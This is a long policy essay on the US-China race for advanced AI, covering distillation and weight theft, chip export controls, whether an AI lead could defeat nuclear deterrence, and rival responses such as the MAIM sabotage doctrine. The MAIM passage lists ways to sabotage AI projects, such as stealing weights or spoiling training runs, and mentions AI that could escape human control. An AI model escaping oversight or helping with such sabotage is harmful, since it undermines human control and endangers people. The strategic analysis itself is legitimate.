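A follower saves much of the cost of research because it knows that a method works before spending anything on it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, the model with which OpenAI introduced long step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. OpenAI kept the details private but published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more compute to answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, after copying and improving on American training techniques.

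Distillation lets a follower train its model on the outputs of a leader's model without seeing how that model works inside. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports strict chip controls, so it had an interest in publicising the case. Distillation works best when the follower already has a capable model to train, and it passes on the abilities of the leader's existing models while the leader develops new ones.

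Stealing a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, would be quicker still. The thief would have the whole model without paying to train it, but would need chips to run it and researchers to build a successor. Thieves can also take know-how. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. Much know-how moves legally when people change jobs. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, to lead fundamental research on its models, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI.

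Smuggling reduces the leader's advantage in compute. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips, because only the detected cases are known. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That could make large diversions easier to spot.

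A leader could try to block all of these channels, but it would lose sales. Forethought examines this cost by asking whether a country with AGI could outgrow the rest of the world. If growth accelerates as an economy gets bigger, a large economy pulls further ahead of a small one. But the other countries can trade with each other and grow as one bloc, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, or more than half when combined with its allies.

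Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might design robots for a German factory, and Germany would then have both the robots and the experience of building them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, most likely through a coalition that extended existing chip controls. The essay is openly speculative, and most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

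### Export controls as a way to prolong a lead

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports to China since they began in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began reviewing applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

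In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules on renting AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centres, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. BIS (2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad.

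Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed and arithmetic precision. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. For comparison, DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 somewhat weaker Nvidia chips.

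The requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. Data centres that already rent more than this amount to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

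The rule has gaps. It adds up capacity across data centres only if they are linked, so a Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. That would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for many experiments or serving customers. The rule also exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies, and data centre operators may struggle to tell what a customer is running.

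Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, and it backed a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says its 2023 rules already banned the practice. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split inside the government because, according to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

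There is good evidence that the controls slow China down. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent so many chips in Southeast Asia or pay smugglers if Huawei's weaker and scarcer chips had met their needs. The effect on the lead is harder to measure, because American companies spend more and would probably have more compute even without the controls. The think tank IFP estimates that each doubling of the compute advantage adds a little over three months to the lead, so by its estimate, controls that halve China's compute would add about that much.

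The controls have also given China reasons to do without American suppliers. Huawei now has guaranteed customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and Chinese engineers have more to gain from getting better results out of weaker hardware. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported. Beijing was thus willing to accept a shortage to build up its own industry. But China had set out to make its own high-end chips long before 2022, so the controls may have sped up that effort but did not start it.

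Export controls delay China in the short term, but later they leave it with a self-sufficient chip industry. They are therefore most valuable to someone who expects the next few years to decide the contest. If the contest lasts for decades, a delay of a few months may not justify that outcome.

### When breakthroughs compound and when others can copy them

In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration imposed the controls, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, published a framework for disagreements of this kind in *Foreign Affairs*. Their essay, available in full as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is based on three questions. Will AI keep improving itself until it reaches superintelligence, or level off for a long period? Are breakthroughs hard or easy to copy? Is China racing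 for the frontier, or planning to follow and spread cheaper versions? The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and a policy that suits one can fail in another.

The table shows what chip controls would do under the first two questions if China is racing.

| | Hard to copy | Easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress leads to superintelligence | A narrow lead could be decisive, so tighten controls as far as enforcement allows | Controls can buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
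| Progress levels off | Controls slow China, but should not hinder American sales abroad | Controls help little, and may hinder the spread of American systems |

If China is not racing, the United States has more time in all four cases and can slow down for safety. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence first. They advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and check how much damage it would do in the others.

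The framework is useful because people who argue about chip controls often disagree about how AI will develop. Someone who expects compounding breakthroughs that nobody can copy will see the H200 sales as a serious mistake, while someone who expects easy copying and a long plateau may see them as a way to make up lost time in competing for customers. One acknowledged weakness of the framework is that policy can change the answers. Tighter controls make copying harder at first, but they may also persuade China to race and to build the chips that would make the controls useless.

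Current evidence fits the upper right of the table best. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that progress has begun to compound, while China's lag of several months suggests that copying is still fairly easy. Sullivan and Feldman think that in that case the advantage of arriving first might be brief, but could still matter a great deal if progress kept compounding.

American companies could make copying harder by keeping their best models to themselves. Outsiders can't distil a model without its outputs, and Anthropic already has internal models stronger than any it has released. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue it could spend on its next data centre. It could afford this for long only if the model's work on AI research were worth more than customers would pay for access.

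## Judging whether a technical lead becomes power over a nuclear-armed rival

China will still have nuclear weapons however long the American lead in AI lasts. It can resist American demands on matters it considers vital as long as some of those weapons would survive an attack and reach American cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could take it away from a rival by destroying the whole arsenal at once, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or intercepting the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three. It might also produce new kinds of weapons, or an economy that outgrows every other.

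### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

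Aschenbrenner thought the advantage from a lead in AI would hold even against a nuclear power. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

On his figures, the value of a lead depends on how fast technology advances. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, the same as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. At that pace, the present lead of four to eight months would be worth three to seven years. A six-month lead would match the coalition's only if military technology advanced 40 times faster than normal and the leader could build and deploy the new weapons before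 its rival caught up. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training with them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, yet the coalition still stopped short of Baghdad and left Saddam Hussein in power.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had held up. He predicted models that give better answers by thinking longer, months before OpenAI released the first one. He also expected electricity to limit the growth of American data centres. His political forecasts did worse. He expected the US government to absorb the leading AI companies by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress, and there was little sign of either. The military claim remains untested because no state has superintelligence. A good record on computing trends is only weak evidence for it, since it also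 depends on oceans, factories and nuclear strategy.

### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon answered this kind of argument in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND published. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population, so size and wealth largely decided who could coerce whom. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and it has kept building them despite American superiority.

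Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the matter in dispute. Better AI would make the leader militarily stronger, but the rival could still raise the risk of nuclear war unless the leader could disarm it or stop nearly every weapon it launched. Fearon considers both unlikely, largely because the rival has so many ways to respond, many of them cheap.

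### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find all of its missile submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them almost simultaneously. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours, in the same interview as Lalwani, that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

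*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes the systems an attacker would need to track a rival's submarines and mobile launchers. A large constellation of radar satellites would track the launchers on land and spot the faint wakes that moving submarines can leave on the surface. Other satellites would use lasers to find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and a fleet of underwater drones would follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale thinks AI could make projects on this scale affordable by the mid-2030s.

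Sanchez (2026) is more doubtful. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* found that only one of the proposed technologies, AI analysis of passive sonar, can improve detection. He expects modest gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warming seas are also shortening sonar's detection range in most areas, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024). *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) instead forecasts that submarines will probably be detectable despite countermeasures by the 2050s, which is still decades away.

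Faster science could bring the date forward. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The world would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The United States began building the first of them in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Slow construction can therefore hurt the defender as well as the attacker. But the attacker has to build a network that covers the oceans, while the defender can begin with a simple decoy that plays recorded submarine noise.

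Geography favours American missile submarines over Chinese ones. Stefanick (2025) expects a hunt for American missile submarines to cost enormous sums with a very uncertain result, partly because they have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese submarines must pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, and the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines through similar chokepoints during the Cold War. China can compensate by keeping its submarines near home, where its own sensors help to protect them. It also has missiles on trucks that can hide in tunnels and under bridges. Horowitz (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China wants to challenge American power under the sea but does not yet have the capacity. An American lead would therefore probably endanger China's submarines sooner than a Chinese lead would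 endanger America's.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Missile defence has usually failed because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this ratio by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace products expensive. The country leading in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States once abandoned this idea because of its cost, but is now pursuing it again through its Golden Dome programme.

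Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut in costs, but he expects AI to cut them only about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production, which is possible because much of the price of components such as satellite sensors also reflects research and testing.

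A rival can also avoid the interceptors. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing partly because it worries about American missile defence. A state could also smuggle warheads into the enemy's country in advance. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how Ukraine did something similar with conventional weapons in June 2025, when it hid drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, most of which housed nuclear-capable bombers. The raid showed how hard it is to keep weapons out of a large country, but it also showed that bombers parked at known airfields are vulnerable, which supports the opposing argument that a state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they are used.

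### Cyberattacks, new weapons and a larger economy

A lead of a few months would matter most for a cyberattack, because it requires almost no physical construction. A good enough attack might stop launch orders from reaching the missiles. But Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. A state that fears such attacks can separate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them.

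New weapons need factories, supplies and trained units. Robots could speed up the factory work, but they have to be built first. Fearon points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people with conflicting interests still have to make thousands of decisions, which a better AI can't settle by itself. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mostly on how well militaries absorb it.

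Such weapons could still decide smaller wars. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that America's nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They think a state with a lead in AI could win proxy wars around the world. If China had that lead, the United States could probably still defend its own territory but not prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI is therefore much more likely to give a state power over its rival's friends and neighbours than over the rival itself.

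Economic growth requires the most construction, including power stations, mines and robot factories. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies of equal size grew at 30% and 5% a year for a decade, the faster one would end up about eight times as large as the other. But Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still can't force Russia to give up what Russia considers vital. Greater wealth would help mainly by paying for satellites, interceptors and other equipment that might weaken a nuclear deterrent.

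### How many warheads have to survive

Suppose a state has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly the size of China's arsenal, and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, leaving six. Few political goals would be worth the loss of six cities, so an attack that is 99% successful could still be a disaster for the attacker.

To be confident of destroying everything, the attacker needs much better odds. If it has the same chance p of destroying each warhead, and each result is independent of the others, then

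chance that none survive = p^600.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Missile defence would help, but less than one might expect. If six warheads survive and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 47% chance that at least one gets through.

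In practice the results would be linked, because many warheads share a submarine or a base. An attacker with a 95% chance of sinking each of six submarines would still have a 26% chance of missing at least one, and a large missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. This link can also help the attacker, since a method that finds one submarine may find them all. Nobody can measure these probabilities by rehearsing the attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output if it gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

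A few surviving warheads deter an attack only if the attacker believes the victim would use them. A government with six warheads left might hesitate to fire them at an enemy that could still destroy all its cities. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield weapons might cut the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would make it more plausible that the victim would hold back. But an attacker that relied on this would risk losing its own cities if the victim retaliated.

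### Means that nobody foresees

These objections concern methods that people can already describe, and a superintelligence might find others. Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites a report that compares a sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

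Fearon replies that if AI may do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and a government could not safely trust even itself with such power. He thinks it is more useful to look for limits. For example, if a general chooses between plans of attack by privately flipping a coin, the enemy's AI cannot predict the choice, however intelligent it is. Other limits he describes seem weaker. Large organisations change slowly, for instance, but an AI-run factory might need far fewer people to agree to a change.

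The possibility of unforeseen methods deserves some weight, though nobody can say how much. But the leading country would need good reason to believe a new method worked before risking its cities on it. It could gain that confidence, and frighten its rival, by harmlessly demonstrating part of the method, for example by telling the rival where each of the rival's submarines had been for the past month. A demonstration would also warn the rival to change its defences.

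### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has once before had a seemingly decisive weapon that its rival lacked. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over Eastern Europe. When the foreign ministers met in London that September, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and refused to give way, and the conference ended without agreement. By early 1948 Soviet-backed communists controlled most of Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It took an eleven-month airlift to outlast the blockade. The United States also failed to win Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan for international control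 of atomic energy.

The American atomic monopoly did have some value. It reassured Western Europe while the United States sent most of its soldiers home. Soviet troops also left northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure, but historians have found no record of the ultimatum that Truman later claimed to have sent.

The results were disappointing partly because the United States had few bombs. In 1947 it had only about a dozen, none assembled for use. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. A threat to destroy cities was also hard to believe when the dispute concerned the government of Romania or Bulgaria. In 1957 Henry Kissinger similarly objected that the nuclear threats of his own time were too dangerous to be credible, as Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

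The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that closely copied an American design. Spies had supplied much of the information. The Soviet Union had caught up in about four years, roughly half the time the CIA expected. Weeks before the test, the agency had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The comparison suggests that a leader may overestimate how long its lead will last and how much it can demand in the meantime. It also shows the delay between having a technology and having enough of it to win a war. In one respect, the United States would be in a worse position with a lead in AI than Truman was, because China already has a nuclear arsenal, while the Soviet Union had none in 1945. Copying is also easier now. Dubach notes that a bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium, whose supply states could control, whereas anyone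 who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit.

But a leader in AI might stay ahead of its copiers through recursive self-improvement, whereas an atomic bomb could not help to design a better bomb. AI could also improve many weapons and industries together, so a rival might have to respond to dozens of changes at once.

### Signs that a lead is turning into power

Test scores would be weak evidence that a technical lead had become power over a nuclear-armed rival, because most of the obstacles are physical. Better evidence would be equipment that works outside the laboratory and the speed at which a country can produce it.

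| Route | Evidence that the lead is becoming usable | Evidence that is easy to overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | The leader can follow its own quietest submarines for months in exercises | Better results on recorded sonar data |
| Missile defence | Interceptors cost less than missiles and work against large salvos with decoys | A successful test against one missile |
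| Cyberattack | AI repeatedly breaks into well-defended military networks that have no outside connection | High scores on hacking benchmarks |
| New weapons | The time from design to trained units falls from a decade to a year or two | An impressive prototype |
| Economic growth | Output and electricity supply grow by more than 10% a year for several years | Rising share prices of AI companies |

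Pruet and colleagues propose two further measures. One is how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain. The other is how long a government would need to put the country's computing power to work for a national purpose after deciding to do so. A country with huge commercial data centres could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Some of the evidence in the table would be secret, especially evidence about submarines and hacking, so outsiders would also have to watch how the rival behaves. If China disperses its missiles or builds more of them, it may be worried, but it may also be restoring its deterrent. If it conceded something it has long called vital, such as its claim to Taiwan, that would be much stronger evidence that the lead had given the United States power over it.

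## Predicting how the rival will respond

China can respond to an American lead in AI long before the lead gives the United States any power over China. Some responses work best early, because a data centre is easier to disable than the weapons its AI might later help design. A lead is secure only if none of these responses can stop or offset it. The United States would face the same choices if China were ahead.

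A trailing state has seven broad options, which it can combine.

| Response | More likely if the trailing state | Less likely if the trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Race harder | thinks it can catch up, or that a close second place is worth having | lacks chips or money |
| Steal | finds the leader's companies poorly guarded | lacks the compute to run what it steals |
| Sabotage | fears the leader's next model and can hide its own part | expects discovery and retaliation |
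| Attack | expects a large, lasting loss of power soon | thinks an attack would fail or lead to nuclear war |
| Seek allies or other leverage | controls something that other countries need | has little to offer them |
| Bargain | would settle for a draw and can check compliance | expects the leader to cheat |
| Accept | trusts its nuclear weapons to protect what it values most | thinks the leader wants to overthrow its government |

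China already does several of these things at once. Its companies race and distil, and its government has used its control of minerals to bargain. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that makers of chips and weapons need. Three weeks later Presidents Xi and Trump agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Despite its lead in AI, the United States made a concession on the export controls that help to preserve that lead.

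A state that can steal the leader's models has less reason to bomb its data centres, so better security against theft might make an attack more likely. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. The most violent response might therefore come from a state that was never close to leading in AI.

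### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The next month, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the beliefs behind such a race also make it self-defeating. The paper accepts those beliefs for the sake of argument and works out how a rival that shared them would respond.

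1. Superintelligence gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt slow gains, and it requires a way around nuclear deterrence.
2. Governments put their survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Otherwise they would have no reason to race for it.
3. The trailing state therefore sees the leader's project as a threat to its survival, whatever the leader promises.
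4. It has to act before the project succeeds, because by the first assumption it could not resist afterwards.
5. It therefore has reason to steal the leader's work or attack the data centres and chip factories behind it.

Better security makes it harder for the rival to copy the leader's work and keep pace, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not try to stop the leader, and reject them all. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, so the leader would not need to race either. The leader might conceal its progress, but its use of power, equipment and staff would reveal a project this large. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety.

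The first of these rejections is too quick. A government that cares little about superintelligence today may care a great deal next year, as Sullivan and Feldman expect of China. If the US government foresees this change, it has a reason to race now, before China has a reason to attack.

The argument is also weaker when governments are unsure. Racing costs money, whereas attacking a nuclear power risks catastrophe, so a government needs much less conviction to race than to attack. Suppose that p is the chance that the leader's project will end in domination, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, and w is the chance that the attack would cause a war just as bad as domination. Attacking then makes sense only if

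p × s > w.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing such a war, p must exceed 60% to justify it. A government that put p at 20% might spend heavily on AI but would have no good reason to attack. The danger of an attack would grow as the project advanced and p rose, or if the government found a form of sabotage less likely to cause war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But the result depends heavily on how much each state values racing alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would need to see more than a 50% chance that its rival will hold back.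 If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

### Would China believe it, see it coming and be able to act?

Chinese leaders would have to believe that American AI threatened their survival, strongly enough to risk war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. They could still change their minds. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as a form of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). A private company's model could therefore alarm Beijing even if Washington had no plans for it.

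China would also have to notice the danger in time. Satellites can find large data centres but can't detect what they are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of deterrence admit. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up with the company's cooperation, but a foreign government would have to spy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway, and that security at most AI companies is lax.

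China's response also depends on how fast AI progresses. If AI's self-improvement took only days, China might notice too late to respond. If it took many years, China could probably keep up, and the United States might never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks China is most likely to have both the time and the reason to respond if progress takes months to years.

Finally, China would need a method that worked at a risk it could accept. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI companies could also limit the damage from a cyberattack, because they use many data centres with different equipment and can switch off the power if they detect an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably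 won’t work*, add that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They also think that treating data centres as missile targets would break with existing norms. Those norms may already be weakening, because Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence that a state would start a war to sabotage a rival's AI.

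Delaney puts rough numbers on these steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The same figures imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause at least that much delay, and a 17% chance that the United States continues despite them. These are one analyst's judgements, but a leader should worry about the 17% as well as the 25%. A six-month delay would erase most or all of the current American lead if China kept working in the meantime.

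### The leader may be the likelier attacker

RAND's main study of this question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), puts the risk of war lower. It compares three ways in which pressure for preventive attack could lead to war, and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms but more likely to start over an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than over an attempt to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

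The study weighs four factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The newsletter Import AI quotes its finding that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. Advisers who convince a government that AI will be that powerful could therefore make an attack more likely.

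The leader could plausibly be the more likely attacker. A state that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to risk war based on a forecast, while a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect to win. History offers some support for this. In the early 1960s the United States, which had nuclear weapons, seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

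The finding points American strategists to a danger that the Manhattan Trap leaves out. An American government that reached AGI first might feel pressure to attack China as China caught up, especially if it had come to depend on its lead for security.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM's threats of sabotage on the expectation that no great power would do nothing while a rival built AI that could dominate it or escape human control. The responses they describe escalate from quiet to violent.

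1. Spy on AI companies through their staff's devices, messages and offices.
2. Sabotage covertly, for example by stealing model weights, making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Launch open cyberattacks that delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Attack data centres or their power plants with physical weapons.
5. Attack many data centres at once, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

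For this to deter anyone, each government must know that the other is willing to escalate, and must recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war. Both must also be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose talks about what would trigger a response, inspections that might use AI to protect company secrets, and data centres built far from cities.

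They also advise governments not to fortify their data centres. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They consider fortification impractical in any case, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

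In nuclear deterrence, a launch is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who is responsible, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a dangerous AI project has no equivalent of a launch, that rivals may not see it coming, and that nobody knows whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need to meet the conditions for nuclear retaliation because it does not depend on retaliation. A state would disable a project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building a bomb.

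This answers the point about retaliation but makes MAIM look less stable. Iran's nuclear programme survived Stuxnet, and the United States was bombing it 15 years later. The proposal's public presentation has also been inconsistent, since *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, says that a dangerous project must "provoke retaliation".

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

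Critics worry most about the red line, the point at which a government would respond. MIRI notes that AI improves gradually and across many skills together, so a company could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design the next generation without people. They add that threats can work without exact lines. The United States has never said what kind of cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

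A vague threat may deter a state from something it rarely has reason to do, such as attacking a power grid. It is less likely to stop AI companies from making improvements that they profit from every month. The proposed line is also unclear. METR found that AI already causes most of Anthropic's speed-up, even though the company's research is not fully automated.

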